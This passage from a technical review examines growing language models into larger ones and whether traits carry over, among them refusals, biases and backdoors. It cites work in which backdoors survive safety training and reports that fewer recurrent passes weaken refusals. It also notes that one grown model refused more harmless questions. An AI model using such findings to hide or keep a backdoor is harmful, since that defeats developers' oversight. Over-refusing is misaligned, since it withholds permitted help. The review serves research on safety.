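The noise is necessary because units whose weights are all zero never start learning. In a test that grew a 32-million-parameter model to 286 million, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with very slight noise (a standard deviation of 0.0001) and 2.46 with the standard amount. Shrinking the inherited weights keeps them from dominating the new ones. Factors between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best, while factors near 1 left the larger model too close to the smaller one and factors near 0 erased most of what the smaller one had learned.

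Shrink-zero-perturb led to lower losses than Net2Net's widening rule on models of up to 610 million parameters. It also did better than HyperCloning in three comparisons. In the largest, from 77 to 287 million parameters, the loss early in training was 3.14 with shrink-zero-perturb and 4.18 with HyperCloning, but by the end the losses were 1.67 and 1.69. HyperCloning could preserve the function only approximately in that case, because the child was 2.5 times as wide as its parent. Shrink-zero-perturb also did better in the other two comparisons, where the children were exactly two and three times as wide.

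Exact function preservation is therefore unnecessary for good training, at least when widening this kind of model. But these experiments may understate the value of exact preservation, because they restarted training with a fresh optimizer and a full-sized learning rate, which can destroy the preserved function.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the grown model beat the one trained from scratch on all six benchmarks that Mallik and colleagues tried. Most of the scores were close to guessing. On MMLU, for example, the grown model scored 26.4% and the other 26.0%, while guessing gives 25%. The clearest difference was on questions about everyday physical situations, where the grown model scored 64.6% and the other 60.2%. Mallik and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and call the comparison a sanity check.

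### The largest useful growth factor

For a given child size and amount of computation, Mallik and colleagues plotted the loss against the growth factor, counting training from scratch as a factor of 1. They fitted a parabola to the results, with the growth factor on a logarithmic scale. The lowest point of the parabola gives the best growth factor. Beyond it, the loss rises again, and the factor at which it reaches the from-scratch loss is the largest useful one.

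Because the fitted parabola is symmetric, the largest useful growth factor is roughly the square of the factor that gives the greatest advantage. In one case, the two were 12.4 and 3.5. The parabola also implies that growing is worse than training from scratch beyond the largest useful factor, but the actual advantage might only fade to zero.

For a child of 287 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the largest useful factor changed as follows during the run:

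| Share of the full training computation | Parent's training left out | Parent's training included |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 52% | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 76% | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 88% | 5.0 | 1 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 1 |

A limit of 1 means that growth no longer helps. The limit falls throughout the run, so a large growth factor that looks good early may not help by the end. Resampling the data gives a final limit of 4.2, give or take 2.2, when the compute used to train the parent is excluded, so the exact limit is uncertain. With Net2Net's rule, the limit fell to 1 before the end of the run, even with the parent's compute excluded.

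The drop to 1 in the right-hand column may come partly from the learning-rate schedule. Mallik and colleagues lower the learning rate during the last fifth of each run, which covers only the last two rows. Training a parent of 134 million parameters on the same number of tokens per parameter as the child takes about 22% as much computation as training the child. If the parent's computation is included in the child's total, the child has completed only 78% of its own run when the from-scratch network finishes, and its learning rate hasn't started to fall. A fairer test would shorten the child's schedule so that parent and child together use as much computation as the from-scratch network.

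Mallik and colleagues advise doubling the number of parameters when resources are too limited to find the limit. A factor of 2 is close to the most beneficial factor at the end of this run (2.3) and well below the limit in the middle column. They tested only widening, so the advice may not apply to adding layers.

### Dilution of the parent's structure

Mallik and colleagues attribute the limit to dilution of the parent's structure. When a network doubles in size, its parent supplies half of its weights, but at a growth factor of 20 the parent supplies only 5%. They tracked several statistics of the weights while training a 286-million-parameter child, including how many independent directions each weight matrix used and how much it changed between checkpoints. The higher the growth factor, the more closely these statistics followed those of a network trained from scratch.

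Dilution explains why the advantage disappears, since a child that is nearly random should train like a random network, but not why such a child would do worse than a random network. Mallik and colleagues suggest that the inherited part holds the child in a poor region of possible weights, but their measurements don't test this.

The measurements also compare how networks train, not how similar the child is to its parent. A grown network whose tables change at the same rate as a randomly initialized network's could still contain recognizable parts of its parent or share some of its behavior. But the result makes a high growth factor a poor choice for anyone who wants to preserve that behavior.

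### Longer training, smaller advantage

To predict when training from scratch catches up, Mallik and colleagues fitted a standard formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. They fitted the constants separately for networks grown to roughly twice their original size and for networks trained from scratch. In this comparison, growth is most clearly better up to about 20 tokens per parameter, and they recommend it mainly in that range.

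Their published constants support this advice less firmly for larger models. With 100 million parameters, the fitted loss curves for grown networks and networks trained from scratch cross at roughly 50 tokens per parameter. With a billion parameters they never cross, mostly because the fits give different values for E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data: 1.28 for the grown networks and 1.40 for the others. E should depend on how predictable the text is, not on the starting weights, so the fits are an unreliable guide far beyond the 30 tokens per parameter that Mallik and colleagues tested.

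### Overtrained parents

Developers now commonly train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model that has learned more is cheap to run. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied what such parents are worth. In more than 450 runs, with models of up to a billion parameters, they varied both the number of tokens used to train the parent, D₁, and the number used after growth, D₂. They found that the loss follows

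L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

The factor D₁^(−α₁) means that a better-trained parent gives the larger network a better start, but the term α₃ log D₁ makes the loss fall more slowly with each further token.

For stacking, which doubles the number of layers, a version of the fit that covers several model sizes gives A = 33.4, α₁ = 0.087, α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003, with natural logarithms. A parent trained on 10 billion tokens then leaves an exponent of 0.119 − 0.003 × 23.0 = 0.050 for D₂, and a parent trained on a trillion tokens leaves 0.036. The part of the loss that depends on training data works out as follows:

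| Parent's training | After 100 billion further tokens | After 1 trillion further tokens | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The child of the better-trained parent is ahead in both columns, but its lead shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02. According to the formula, the lead disappears when log D₂ equals α₁/α₃, at about 4 trillion tokens here, after which the child of the less-trained parent is ahead. The crossing point is very sensitive to α₃. The value 0.003 could be rounded from anything between 0.0025 and 0.0035, which would put the crossing point anywhere from 60 billion to more than a thousand trillion tokens.

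Liew and Kato did not clearly observe such a reversal. They grew a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using parents trained on 9 billion and 74 billion tokens. The child of the longer-trained parent was ahead by 0.0083 after 148 billion further tokens and by 0.0043 after 258 billion, so longer training of the parent still helped, though the advantage shrank as the child trained. In a much smaller model, trained on far more tokens for its size, random variation hid any difference.

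Training from scratch can still overtake growth without any reversal between parents. Liew and Kato's curves put the break-even point at 13 trillion tokens for a parent with 100 billion parameters, if the parent, the child and the from-scratch network all train on the same number of tokens. This figure is extrapolated from models a hundredth of the size.

The slowdown also occurs without stacking. Liew and Kato saw it when they widened a network with a function-preserving rule, and even when they kept a model at its original size and trained it on program code or mathematics. They looked for a cause in the size of the weights, the variability of the loss and the curvature of the loss around the starting weights, but found no clear pattern in any of them. Only the size of the gradients rose consistently with the amount of training the parent had received, and this may be a symptom of the slowdown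 rather than its cause.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, present similar results as an argument in favour of growth. They doubled the depth of a 3-billion-parameter mixture of experts at different points in its training, and then gave every child the same amount of further computation. The scores are average accuracies in percent:

| Parent's training steps | Score at the start | Score at the end | Gain |
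|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (larger network from scratch) | 30.6 | 38.8 | 8.2 |
| 8,000 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 6.4 |
| 48,000 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 4.9 |
| 88,000 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 2.6 |

Better-trained parents produced better children, as Wang and colleagues emphasize, but the gain from further training shrank by more than half between the second row and the last. The last parent was also at a disadvantage because its learning rate had already begun to fall and growth raised it again. When they instead fixed the total computation, including the parent's training, most grown models did about as well as the one trained from scratch or slightly better. The children grown latest did worse because too little computation remained to train them. Wang and colleagues recommend using at least as much computation to train the child as the parent, to within an order of magnitude.

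Their results also suggest growing a well-trained parent by placing each copied layer directly after its original (1, 1, 2, 2 and so on). This worked better than stacking once the parent had been trained on more than about 20 tokens per active parameter. In trained networks, the weights tend to get larger from the lower layers to the upper ones. Copying in place preserves this gradual increase, whereas stacking interrupts it where one copy ends and the next begins.

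### The same pattern in upcycling

*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) had already reported the same formula for dense models converted into mixtures of experts. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained layer are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for the experts to become different from one another.

They calculated that a 1-billion-parameter parent converted into eight experts, two of them active, has a break-even point of only about 4 billion tokens, again giving both stages and the from-scratch network the same number of tokens. The break-even point is even lower for larger parents. But a small error in the fit could change these figures a lot, because their published constants put the losses of the two approaches within about 0.03 of each other from 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens, and the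 fit's typical error on held-out runs was 0.015.

This may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch needed about 120% of the parent's computation to catch up, while the OLMoE paper reported less than 100%. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training and the size of the models. They also find that a developer without a dense model should train the final network directly, because training a parent first and converting it gives a worse result for the same total computation.

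Nakamura and colleagues' upcycled models kept a clear lead over the one trained from scratch, but that comparison didn't count the parent's training.

### Why the reported savings differ

Many of the largest reported savings come from comparisons that don't count the parent's training. Wang and colleagues grew a model from 17 to 70 billion parameters and report 10.6% higher accuracy than a network trained from scratch with "the same extra FLOPs budget" (FLOPs are arithmetic operations). But the grown model had also trained on about 600 billion tokens before its first growth step, which the from-scratch network didn't get to do.

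But the computation used to train the parent can't explain all the differences between these results. Ma and colleagues still saved 55% on GPT-2 when they included it, while Mallik and colleagues, who also included it, found no final advantage from widening models of the same type. Ma and colleagues searched for the best noise and learning rate for growth, while Mallik and colleagues used fixed settings. What is enlarged also matters. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, stacking saved a lot of computation and widening saved none, with the parent's training included in both cases.

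The parents in that comparison had trained on only 10 billion tokens, so they had used little compute and were far from saturated. A developer who has to train a parent specially would do best to keep its training short, as in those experiments. A finished model that someone else has released takes no extra compute to obtain, and it can be worth growing when little compute is available for further training. But the longer the child will train, the stronger the case for starting from scratch.

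### How common growth is

Mallik and colleagues describe growth as largely absent from production, and *Stacking Your Transformers* made a similar observation in 2024, but neither conducted a survey. Mallik and colleagues' claim is also too strong if "production" includes every language model a company has trained for use, because Upstage, KT and ServiceNow have described models grown from smaller ones.

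The clearest counterexample is LongCat-Flash, Meituan's mixture of experts with 560 billion parameters. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), its developers trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, stacked two copies of it, and trained the resulting 28-layer model on about 20 trillion more, so the 14-layer parent used less than 1% of the tokens. In tests on smaller models, the loss rose after stacking, then fell faster than with random starting weights and ended lower. The developers also warn that training the parent for too long may make the larger model learn less from each token, which agrees with Liew and Kato's results. They report no full-size run from scratch, so the compute saving for LongCat-Flash itself is unknown.

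Shravan claims that growth is an open secret. The first part of this claim, that many laboratories grow models, has some public support. Shravan's examples include Qwen1.5-MoE and GroveMoE. Qwen1.5-MoE's developers converted a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters into a mixture-of-experts model that performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter dense model, for roughly a quarter of the training cost. Other developers made GroveMoE by expanding a 30-billion-parameter model partway through its training.

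There is almost no public evidence for the second part, that laboratories keep the practice quiet. The published examples come from developers who were willing to describe their methods, and the GPT-4 report doesn't show that OpenAI reused any weights. Several companies have released models that they grew from smaller ones, but public sources don't show how often the developers of the leading closed models do this.

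## Which behaviours the larger network keeps

If a language model flatters its users or refuses certain requests, a larger model grown from it may do the same. The argument that it will has three steps:

1. An exact growth operator gives the child the parent's output on every input, so the child starts with all of the parent's dispositions.
2. Further training changes only the behaviour that its data and gradients reach.
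3. The child therefore keeps every disposition that its training doesn't reach.

The argument is most troubling for rare behaviour. If a parent gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million, a developer who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one. Exact growth copies the behaviour whether or not anyone has found it.

In practice, many growth operators don't exactly preserve the smaller network's function, and further training affects behaviours that don't appear in the training data. Developers also usually post-train the larger network afresh, and may deliberately replace the dispositions it started with.

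### When growth itself changes the outputs

The larger network is certain to start with all of the smaller one's behaviours only if the growth operator preserves the function the smaller one computes. SOLAR's duplicated layers, bert2BERT's borrowed units and the shrunken weights used by Mallik and colleagues all make the larger network's outputs differ from the smaller one's before any further training.

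Even a drastic change when the network grows can leave much of the parent's learning intact. In an experiment in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, adding layers raised the loss so much that the network's earlier progress seemed to have vanished. But the grown network must have inherited something useful, because it ended with a much lower loss than a network of the same size trained from random weights for the same 120,000 steps.

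Further pretraining is less likely to repair damage to a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, and changing the model's depth may affect that habit. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, and finds that making fewer passes weakens their refusals. SOLAR's method adds an extra pass through some layers, so it could also alter refusals, even though every weight is a copy. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) locates refusal in the feed-forward layers and middle blocks, and depth up-scaling often duplicates middle blocks. A developer could check for such damage before further training by running the same prompts through the original and enlarged models.

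Upcycling can also change outputs. *SPRI* (2026) compared ways of converting a dense model into a mixture of experts for translation with little training data. All the earlier methods it tested moved the output probabilities away from the dense parent's and produced worse translations than fine-tuning the parent without converting it.

### What training reaches

Training on one example usually changes the output on others, because they share weights. After one small gradient step on an example x′, the output on another input x changes by about

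Δf(x) ≈ −η · δ(x′) · [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

Here η is the learning rate, δ(x′) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and ∇f lists how strongly the output depends on each weight. The bracket multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The output on x stays the same only if this sum is zero.

The toy child from the beginning computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 0·ReLU(x) and trains on x = 1, where it outputs 6 instead of the correct 5. For positive x, its slopes are (2x, 3x, x, 0). For x = 2, the bracket is 4·2 + 6·3 + 2·1 = 28, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the output should fall by 0.28. It falls from 12 to 11.72, although training never used x = 2. For x = −1, both units output zero and all the slopes are zero, so the output stays at 0.

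Training therefore leaves a disposition unchanged only if the model uses different weights for the prompts that reveal it than for the training text, or if the effects of many training examples cancel out. In a dense language model, almost every prediction uses almost every weight, so training can affect most dispositions. Some may still change very little, but we can only identify them by measuring.

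Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes weights even where the gradient is zero. In *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion*, Yano, Takase and colleagues (2025) grew language models and trained each child for roughly 30,500 steps, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. With the usual form of weight decay and a learning rate that falls smoothly to zero, a weight that never received a gradient would shrink to about 63% of its starting value over such a run.

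Training can also leave a flaw in place that it could easily have removed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2. The team briefly tried adding 128 learned numbers to the network's inputs, and left them there after abandoning the experiment. Later, replacing all 128 with zeros produced a network that won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement because the reward, which also counted things other than winning, barely changed. Whether a trait lasts therefore depends partly on whether the training objective penalizes it.

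### Forgetting in grown language models

Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, tested how well a model's English survives when it learns other languages. They trained a 180-million-parameter model on English and program code, then used HyperCloning to double its width, giving 572 million parameters. They compared three ways of preparing a model for the new languages:

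| Model | Size during the last part of English training | Size while learning new languages |
|---|---|---|
| Not grown | 180 million | 180 million |
| Grown late | 180 million | 572 million |
| Grown early | 572 million | 572 million |

All three were trained on the same text in the same order. For nine of the twelve new languages, Glocker and colleagues mixed in a little of the original English and code to reduce forgetting. They left it out for Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu, which had the least text.

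When models learned a single new language, the one grown late ended with nearly the same English scores as the one that had not grown, while the one grown early scored higher. When models learned all twelve languages together, the one grown late lost its English more slowly than the one that stayed small, and finished about level with the one grown early. Every model lost some English, so a larger network can start with all of an ability and still lose part of it, even when a little of the training text supports that ability.

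Glocker and colleagues also tested whether the models trained on all twelve languages represented a sentence internally as closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence. The model grown late did best on this test early in training, but its score began to fall after about 140 billion tokens, mainly in the middle layers, and ended below those of the other two models. The late-grown model still scored almost the same on language tasks as the model grown early, so two models can have similar benchmark scores and still organize their knowledge differently. A disposition that depends on those middle layers could change without affecting benchmark scores.

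Freezing the parent's weights preserves its behaviours better. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) doubled the inner width of the feed-forward layers in Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google, which increased its parameter count by about 60%. They used Net2WiderNet's rule of copying units and halving their outgoing weights. They then trained only the new copies on a new task, and checked what the model retained with WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two nouns fits a sentence.

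Ordinary fine-tuning on translation, or on judging whether one scientific statement follows from another, reduced the WinoGrande score almost to zero. The grown model learned these tasks about as well or better and kept nearly all of its WinoGrande score. The results were similar for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. On mathematics problems, also training some of the old weights gave better results, but the model then slowly lost WinoGrande accuracy as more of its layers grew.

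Guessing on a two-choice test would give 50%, so forgetting the answers can't by itself explain a score near zero. The fine-tuned model probably stopped answering in the expected form, for example by translating the question instead. If so, the experiment measured how the model responds as well as what it knows, which makes it one of the closest existing tests of whether a disposition survives in a grown model.

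The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though. Adila and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, more than thirty times the rate Yano and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and a rate that high could make ordinary fine-tuning cause more forgetting than usual. Their claim to have completely eliminated forgetting is also based on this one test of retention.

Freezing alone doesn't guarantee that the larger network keeps its old behaviours either. After the halving, the frozen units supply only half of each feed-forward layer's original output, and training can change the other half. When Adila and colleagues instead added parts that started at zero and froze all the original ones, the model forgot more as they added more layers. LLaMA Pro's legal model also lost general knowledge, even though its original blocks stayed frozen.

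Adila and colleagues also compared how the models carried out a task internally. They found the ten attention heads that mattered most for the task in the original model, added up those heads' average outputs, and did the same for each trained model. For the scientific statements, the similarity to the original was 0.95 after growth and 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. For translation, it was 0.76 and 0.58. Even with good retention, the grown model changed somewhat internally, since only five of the original ten heads were still among its ten most important.

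### Post-training the child

If post-training the child afresh erased every earlier difference between models, the parent's dispositions would hardly matter to users.

Differences between models that arise before post-training can persist after it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added written reflections on safety to the pretraining text of models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. At every size, attacks succeeded less often against these models than against models that received safety training only after pretraining. This suggests that a disposition the child's base model inherits could also affect the finished assistant. But none of these models was grown from a smaller one, so the result doesn't show that dispositions are inherited.

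Post-training may also suppress a disposition without removing it. *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned safety-trained models on data that included unsafe examples, and the models' answers became much more biased and toxic. Safety fine-tuning then quickly restored the earlier behaviour. The safe habits had apparently remained in the weights, and unwanted habits might also remain there after post-training.

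The child's size could make this harder. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier work found that backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger) survived safety training best in the largest models. The earlier researchers put the backdoors directly into models of each size, so it is unknown whether a backdoor that a large model inherits from a small one is equally persistent.

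### OpenAI Five and its surgeries

OpenAI Five is the longest well-documented case of a network that kept its weights through repeated changes of shape. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019 on Dota 2, a strategy game between two teams of five, playing mostly against its current self. Whenever Berner and colleagues changed the game, the network's inputs or its design, they fitted the old weights into the new network and continued training. They did this more than twenty times and called it "surgery".

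Most of the listed surgeries changed the number of parameters by less than 1%, usually to let the network observe something new. The one large growth step came eight weeks into training, when the main layer doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units. This multiplied the total number of parameters by about 3.6, from 43.8 million to 156.7 million.

That step could not be exact because the layer was recurrent, meaning its output at one moment is part of its input at the next. Setting all the new weights to zero would keep the new units identical to one another, and setting them to ordinary random values would disturb the old units. Berner and colleagues used small random values, choosing the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill rating. They don't report whether the agent's style of play changed at that moment.

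To protect what the agent had learned, they also held the learning rate at zero for several hours after each surgery while the optimizer's averages adjusted. They introduced new game features in a growing share of the training games, because a sudden change in one skill could upset others. For example, they once let the network decide when to buy a dead character back into the game, which a script had previously controlled. The network made these decisions badly at first and adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams did the same.

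Early in training, OpenAI Five put large group fights ahead of gathering resources. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly. Later it played more like human experts, giving resources to its strongest characters and avoiding fights when it was behind, but it still relied heavily on group fights. Berner and colleagues conclude that its style kept "many of the characteristics learned early on". They base this on comments from human players and warn that style is hard to analyse rigorously.

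After the project ended, Berner and colleagues trained a network called Rerun from random weights, using the final game and network design throughout. Rerun took about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five and won more than 98% of its games against the final version. The older agent's training history seems to have limited its skill. *OLMoE* suggests that upcycled models may be weaker for a similar reason, because their inherited weights limit further exploration. But Rerun also benefited from training settings learned during the first run, so its lead wasn't due only to the absence of inherited weights.

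The experiment can't show that growth preserved the style of play. The network stayed nearly the same size for the last eight months, and continued training would have carried over old habits even without growth. One fifth of the training games were against earlier versions of the agent, and this could also have kept old tactics useful. The rules, the available items and the training settings changed too, and Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced the style.

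Rerun could have helped separate these causes. If it had also come to rely on group battles, the game and the reward would explain the habit without inheritance. Berner and colleagues don't compare the two networks' playing styles, but they do compare their estimates of who was winning during one match. As Rerun trained, its estimates approached those of OpenAI Five, although the two shared no training games or weights. A strong resemblance between two networks that learned the same task is therefore weak evidence of inheritance.

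### How alike neighbouring sizes behave

Yano and colleagues directly measured how closely a child model resembles its parent. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters and grew it to 2, 4 and 8 billion, making it wider and deeper each time. They used bert2BERT's advanced initialization, which doesn't preserve the parent's function, and trained each child on 30 tokens per parameter. They also trained separate models of all four sizes from random weights. The two families performed about equally well, and the grown family took 25% less computation.

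For each pair of neighbouring sizes, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to every possible next token in 10,000 pieces of educational web text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_small(v) · log(P_small(v) / P_large(v)),

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary and averaged over the text. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If the smaller model gave two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the larger gave each 50%, D would be 0.37.

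| Sizes compared | Trained separately | Grown | Grown, higher learning rates at smaller sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 billion | 0.2821 | 0.2162 | 0.2538 |
| 2 and 4 billion | 0.3087 | 0.2265 | 0.2542 |
| 4 and 8 billion | 0.4584 | 0.3378 | 0.3518 |

When every size used the same learning rate, divergence was 23% to 27% lower in the grown family. Each child had trained on much more text than its parent, so at a growth factor of 2, some resemblance remained after substantial training.

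The last column suggests that higher learning rates take a child further from its parent. In that family, Yano and colleagues raised the peak learning rate to 0.0011 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.0007 for the 4-billion one, and left it at 0.0003 for the largest. Divergence increased over the ordinary grown family by 0.038, 0.028 and 0.014 respectively, with larger increases at higher learning rates. This is only suggestive, because the parents' learning rates changed too.

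A second test paired the same grown model with two different smaller models. It used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, to speed up generation. The grown 8-billion-parameter model accepted 93.2% of the tokens drafted by its parent, but only 87.2% of those drafted by a separately trained model of the parent's size. The divergence was 0.3378 between the grown model and its parent, and 0.4281 between the grown model and the other small model. The parent's slightly better language modelling probably explains little of the difference. A better small model could be closer to any good larger model, but the parent's loss on Wikipedia text was only 0.026 lower than the other small model's.

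This is good evidence that the child inherited some of its parent's ways of predicting text. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because the average covers every token in ordinary educational writing. A tendency to refuse requests or make biased recommendations would affect very few of those tokens, so it could disappear without noticeably changing the average.

Yano and colleagues argue that consistent families would also let developers reuse preference data and safety filters across sizes, but they didn't test this. They gave both families the same post-training and compared the quality of their answers. With equal pretraining learning rates and the longer of the two training schedules, the grown 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.21 out of 10 and the separately trained one scored 3.45. At 2 billion parameters, the grown model scored higher, 2.46 to 2.04. The researchers did not measure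 whether, after post-training, a grown model still resembled the smaller one it was grown from.

### Growing a model to change its refusals

A developer can also add capacity specifically to change how a model tends to behave. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *UpSafe°C* with models that had already been post-trained to refuse harmful requests.

They first found the three layers whose internal signals best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In each of these layers, they kept the original feed-forward layer as one expert and added three copies of it as "safety experts". They then trained the copies and the router on safe responses to 1,000 harmful prompts, with the original expert switched off. In a second stage, they froze all the experts, added 915 harmless examples to the training data, and taught the router to use the safety experts for harmful prompts and the original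 for harmless ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the parameter count from 8.03 to 9.62 billion. The table compares the grown models with their parents and with parents fine-tuned for safety at their original size. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and test | Parent | Fine-tuned, not grown | Grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B:** resists manipulative prompts | 65.2 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
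| Answers harmless questions that sound harmful | 93.6 | 90.8 | 94.0 |
| General abilities | 60.2 | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B:** resists manipulative prompts | 40.4 | 62.0 | 72.4 |
| Answers harmless questions that sound harmful | 96.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| General abilities | 60.4 | 58.7 | 61.0 |

The grown models resisted manipulation far better than their parents and kept their general abilities. Another model gave each response one of five ratings for harm, and every response that avoided the worst rating counted as resistant, so a perfect score would not mean that every answer was harmless.

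The new training also had an unintended effect in Qwen, where the grown model refused many more harmless questions than its parent did. Fine-tuning without growth had almost the same effect, so the safety training is a more likely cause than the added experts.

Dispositions can thus change quickly while abilities stay nearly constant. About 1,900 examples were enough here, whereas continued pretraining uses billions of tokens.

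The parent's behaviour also remained available in the grown model. Sun and colleagues added a setting from 0 to 1 that shifts the router between the original expert and the safety experts. They treat 0 as equivalent to the original model, and the results above use 0.5. Someone testing the grown model only at 0.5 would see few of the parent's weaknesses, even though the weights that produce them all remain.

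### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a bias, a refusal habit or an implanted preference survives growth. The nearest equivalent involves a network that stayed the same size. *BadNets* (2017) put a backdoor into a network that recognized American traffic signs, then retrained its upper layers on Swedish signs and left the lower ones unchanged. The retrained network classified ordinary Swedish signs slightly better than a clean one did, but its accuracy dropped when the backdoor's trigger appeared. The clean network showed no similar drop. Leaving the lower layers unchanged made the backdoor more likely to survive.

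A direct test would start with two parent networks that are identical except for one trait. The simplest trait would be a preference between two equally good answers, which ordinary text neither supports nor contradicts. A researcher would grow both parents in the same way, train the larger networks on the same data, and measure the trait at regular intervals. The training data must include no text generated by either parent, since traits can also pass through generated data.

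Let q₁ be how often the parent with the trait gives the preferred answer, and q₀ how often the other parent does. If p₁ and p₀ are the same frequencies for their children, the share of the trait that survives is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / (q₁ − q₀).

Suppose the parents choose the preferred answer 90% and 50% of the time, and after 10 billion tokens of training their children choose it 70% and 54% of the time. Then R = (70 − 54)/(90 − 50) = 0.4, so 40% of the trait remains. With an exact growth operator, R always starts at 1.

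The from-scratch control, trained on the same general text as the trait-free parent and its child, would show how often a network without a parent chooses the preferred answer. Dispositions vary with size and data. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that gender stereotypes in BERT models rose slightly with size on one body of training text and seemed to fall on another. In the example, if the control also chose the preferred answer 54% of the time, the rise from 50% to 54% would come from the text or the larger size.

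The researcher would repeat all this at growth factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8. A factor of 1 means continuing to train the parent without growing it, which separates the effect of growth from the effect of further training. If R falls equally fast at factors of 1 and 2, training is erasing the trait and growth makes no difference. If R falls faster at 8, that would suggest that the dilution Mallik and colleagues describe affects behaviour as well as weights.

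To test the claim about undiscovered behaviour, the researcher could use a second trait that appears only after a rare phrase missing from the training text. After pretraining, all the networks should receive the same post-training and be tested again. The researcher should also count how many examples each network needs to relearn the trait, because a child that relearns it unusually quickly may have kept it in a hidden form.

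The experiment would need relatively little compute. With a parent of 125 million parameters, the largest child would have 1 billion. Training the two children and the from-scratch network on 20 billion tokens at each of the four sizes, with three runs of each to allow for random variation, would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly an eighth of what Yano and colleagues used for their grown family. Models this small can show a simple preference, but a convincing test of refusals would probably need larger ones.

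## What the weights of parent and child still share

Researchers can often tell that a model was grown from a smaller one by comparing the two models' weights. Shared weights may also make it easier to transfer fine-tuned behaviour from the small model to the large one, or to pass a trait between them by training one on text the other generated.

### A fingerprint from the spread of attention weights

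Thakur and Khoury's ancestry test can't compare models of different depths or widths. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, avoid this restriction by reducing each weight table to a single number, the standard deviation of its weights. They do this for attention's query, key, value and output tables in every layer, so a 48-layer model has four lists of 48 numbers. They then rescale each list to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which leaves only the pattern across layers. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their lists, averaged over the four kinds of table.

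If one model has fewer layers, linear interpolation stretches its list to match the other's length. For example, stretching (1, 3, 2) from three layers to five gives (1, 2, 3, 2.5, 2).

Some growth operators leave this fingerprint intact. Upcycling copies the attention tables unchanged, so the child's lists are identical to its parent's before it is trained. HyperCloning replaces a table W with four copies of W/2. This halves the standard deviation in every layer, and the rescaling removes that common factor.

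Depth up-scaling is harder to detect this way because interpolation stretches the parent's list evenly, while SOLAR's list begins with the parent's values for layers 1–24 and continues with those for layers 9–32. If the spread of the weights rose by the same amount at each layer of the parent, an untrained child built like SOLAR would have a correlation of only 0.87 with the parent. A pattern with more frequent rises and falls would match even less well. A low correlation therefore doesn't rule out that the child was made by stacking the parent's layers.

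### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, writing as the group HonestAGI, used the fingerprint to accuse Huawei of upcycling its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query tables, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. They also found nearly the same curves in models known to descend from one another, including Qwen1.5-MoE and its dense parent.

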